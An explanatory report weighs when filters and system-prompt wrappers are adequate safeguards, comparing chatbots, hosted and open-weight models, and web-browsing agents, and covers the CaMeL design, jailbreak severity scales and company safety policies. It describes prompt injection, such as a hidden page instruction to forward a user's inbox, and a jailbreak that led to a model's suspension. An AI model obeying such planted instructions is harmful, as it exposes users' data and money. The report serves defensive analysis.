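The conditions give different answers for four common kinds of system.

| | Customer-service bot | Hosted model with dangerous biology knowledge | Open-weight release of the same model | Agent that reads untrusted web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm from one success | An embarrassing reply or a wrong promise | Usually small, but large if it supplies a missing step | The same | Stolen money, leaked or deleted data |
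| Successes needed | One, for little gain | Usually many | Usually many, with unlimited attempts | One |
| Detection in time | Usually | Possible | No | Often too late |
| Control of copies | Yes, by the model's supplier | Yes, unless someone steals the weights | No | Usually |
| Unprotected alternatives | Plenty | Depends on the model | The release becomes one | No help to an attacker who wants this user's accounts |

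A shop that runs a customer-service bot can reasonably rely on a system prompt and a filter. It often has no alternative, because it rents the model and can't retrain it. Someone who tricks the bot into writing malware could get the same help elsewhere from that model or a less guarded one. But the shop can't reasonably rely on these patches alone if the bot can issue refunds or open other customers' records. Resilient Cyber similarly says that the same jailbreak creates very different risks in a service chatbot and in a model with autonomous access to a company's production systems. The shop should put the refund limit in its payment software, where a prompt can't change it.

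A hosted model with dangerous biology knowledge is a harder case. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested, so the developer has to assume that some attackers will get through. How well patching works then depends on how many answers those attackers need and whether monitoring catches them. It protects best against people with little training, because they need help at many steps.

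METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes two thresholds from Anthropic's safety policy for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use these weapons, and the higher one if it can substantially advance the work of moderately resourced state programmes. A filter that is adequate at the lower threshold may not be at the higher one, because state programmes need fewer answers and have more money and patience to get them. At the higher threshold, developers have good reason to keep the knowledge out of the weights by filtering the training data, or to offer it only to people whose identity they have checked.

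An open-weight release fails the condition on copies, so a filter published alongside the model helps only honest companies that build on it. The model can still be safe enough to release without the filter if it contains little dangerous knowledge, or if equally capable models are already available without protection. Once it is released, other developers can cite it as the unprotected alternative to justify their own releases.

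Patching alone is also unacceptable for an agent that reads untrusted web pages, but for a different reason. The developer may control the model completely, but one successful prompt injection can empty an account before anyone notices. Recent models resist most reused injections, yet Google DeepMind's swarm of attacking agents still succeeded against the most robust ones. A better filter or more training would lower the success rate, but it still wouldn't be safe to give the agent a bank card. The developer can reduce the risk more by limiting what the agent can do.

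### Limiting what the agent can do

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that prevents planted instructions from determining an agent's actions, without trying to recognise them. One model, the planner, reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. Another model reads the web pages, emails and files, but can't use tools and can only return data. Ordinary software runs the program.

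Suppose a woman asks her agent to check the price of a washing machine at three shops and email the cheapest offer to her brother. The planner writes a program that opens three pages, gets a price from each, picks the lowest and sends one email. One page contains a hidden instruction to forward her inbox to a stranger. The instruction may fool the model that reads the page, but the program takes only a price from that model and has no step that opens the inbox.

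Fixing the steps in advance is not enough, because planted text can still change the data that goes into them. If the agent had to look up the brother's address in a shared document, anyone who could edit the document could substitute their own. CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a set of rules. One rule might be that the agent can't send a private file to an address from an outside source unless the user approves.

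CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with these guarantees in force, compared with 84% for the same system without the defence. That drop is modest compared with the effect of the PIGuard filter, which nearly halved the number of tasks Llama 3.3 70B completed in the twelve-defence study, although the models and tests differed.

CaMeL is also a wrapper, since it doesn't change the model's weights. It has an advantage over a filter because ordinary code enforces its guarantee, which holds even when an attack completely fools the model that reads the page. The guarantee covers only actions that the rules forbid, so a dishonest shop could still plant a false price and make the agent recommend the wrong washing machine. Someone also has to write good rules, and users who see too many requests for approval will start to approve everything. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so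 it doesn't protect against a malicious user.

Tasks also differ in how much planning they allow. An agent can plan a price comparison before it opens a page, but it can't plan ahead if the user has asked it to follow the instructions on the page. For such tasks, the developer can still limit the agent's spending, give it a separate account without private data, or block it from sending anything. If a successful attack could then do only a little harm, a filter may be enough to handle the remaining risk.

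### Rating a bypass

When someone gets past a wrapper, the developer has to decide how urgently to respond. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. Graders use it to score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
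| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and less skill with language models |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

The graders add up the scores and convert the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the grading stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Graders can raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow or unreliable technique has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other known ones.

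The capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a logging tool used by a vast number of programs. The jailbreak would have been serious then, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak has zero capability gain and is rated CJS-0. According to IT Brief, a technique is severe under the scale only if it goes beyond what is widely available or greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources that an attack needs.

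Anthropic uses the same comparison to decide what its classifiers should block. It wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can also find, and to refuse to look for those that only Fable 5 could find. This aim is sensible but hard to implement, because a classifier can hardly determine from code whether a competitor's model would find the flaw in it.

The moving comparison is useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it works less well as a measure of danger. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, the ratings of many existing jailbreaks fall, even though attackers have just gained a new tool. Some safety policies avoid this by using a fixed baseline, so that another company's release doesn't make a dangerous ability count as less dangerous. According to the extracts METR quotes, OpenAI defines its "High" threshold for biological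 and chemical risk by comparing a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI for its weapons threshold.

The comparison also favours Anthropic's position on the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension. Weaker models had matched the results in Anthropic's tests, so the bypass would add little or no capability. That conclusion may well be fair, but Anthropic published the rule only weeks after making that argument to the government.

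Resilient Cyber considers the four axes a reasonable start but objects that they leave out what the jailbroken model can reach and do in a particular deployment. CVSS, the 0-to-10 severity score for software flaws on which Anthropic modelled its scale, has the same problem. It doesn't measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced repair rules based on CVSS with a method that takes such facts into account. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to skip this assessment for jailbreaks, as they did for software flaws.

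The newsletter's author also objects that the companies whose models need rating would own the scale. The author would prefer the work to merge with an independent standards project, ideally the AI Vulnerability Scoring System run by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, but acknowledges being biased as a founding member of that project.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. The system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. A system backed by several developers would make it easier to compare jailbreaks across companies, but it would not answer the objection about ownership, because the forum's members are the companies whose models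 it would rate.

### A demand for safeguards nobody can bypass

In June 2026, US officials appeared to be considering a much stricter standard than any of these scales imply as a condition for restoring access. Willison quotes a 15 June report by the news site Axios, which said one way out of the dispute over Fable 5 was to make sure people couldn't jailbreak Anthropic's models, but that this might be impossible. The Decoder warned that talks would be difficult if the government insisted on "unhackable" models.

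The officials also accused Anthropic of knowing that a jailbreak could occur and of releasing Fable 5 before the government had set up a body to review such models, according to The Decoder. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, says the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. A developer can meet a demand for a quick response, which is very different from a demand for no bypasses at all.

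Experts and the company mostly responded to the stricter demand. Anthropic suspected that no provider could achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and said that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general standard, it would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The Decoder argued that the severity of a breach and the speed of the countermeasures matter more than whether a breach is possible. According to SC Media, the security professionals replied in the open letter that this jailbreak had only made the model review code for security.

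That same month, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, Resilient Cyber reports. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive. Like the other impossibility results, the proof doesn't show how much work the next bypass will take.

These replies are convincing against a demand for perfection, but they don't prove that Anthropic was right to release the model. If nobody can prevent jailbreaks, a developer can conclude that it should either tolerate some or withhold the ability. The choice depends on how much harm a jailbreak can do. Tolerance was reasonable for flaws that other models could also find. But if an ability could cause mass deaths, being unable to prevent jailbreaks would be a reason to keep the model private or remove the knowledge.

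The government lifted the controls while Anthropic was still saying that full robustness was probably impossible. Besides training the new classifier, the company promised to give the government early access to test future models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks promptly.

### What the safety policies require

AI companies' own policies don't require perfect safeguards either. In December 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published policies. All twelve included measures to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and eleven included security for the model's weights, which a patch-only approach depends on. Nine set conditions for halting a planned release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

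These policies generally require developers to control the use of a dangerous ability, whether or not it remains in the model. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a model at its High threshold. A wrapper could meet that standard if the company judged it strong enough. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, when there may be no public product to put a wrapper around. Meta is stricter at its critical risk threshold, where it says it will stop development if it can't mitigate the risk.

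Only seven policies commit the developer to testing a model's full capabilities. This testing is very important when a developer relies on patches alone, because the developer can't judge how much harm a single bypass might do without knowing what the model can do when the wrapper fails.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member company has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and that setting thresholds and developing safeguards for these threats can be difficult. The law leaves much of this work to the companies. According to the extracts METR quotes, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice asks for measurable risk levels, including at least one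 that the model has not yet reached.

UK AISI's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) asks a developer to state what its safeguards must achieve, describe them, collect evidence that they are sufficient, plan how to reassess them after release, and justify the conclusion that all this is enough. A company could satisfy the guidance with a wrapper alone, but it would have to explain why the wrapper was adequate for the particular threat and what new evidence would change that conclusion. The guidance doesn't set a pass mark, such as a minimum number of hours that an expert must need to find a universal jailbreak.

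FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, is closer to a fixed minimum. It consists entirely of defences that other developers already use in their products, so a company that falls short can't easily claim that the standard is impractical. But a standard based on current practice can only bring the weakest companies up to the level of their competitors, and that level may still be too low for a model that could help an expert build a weapon.
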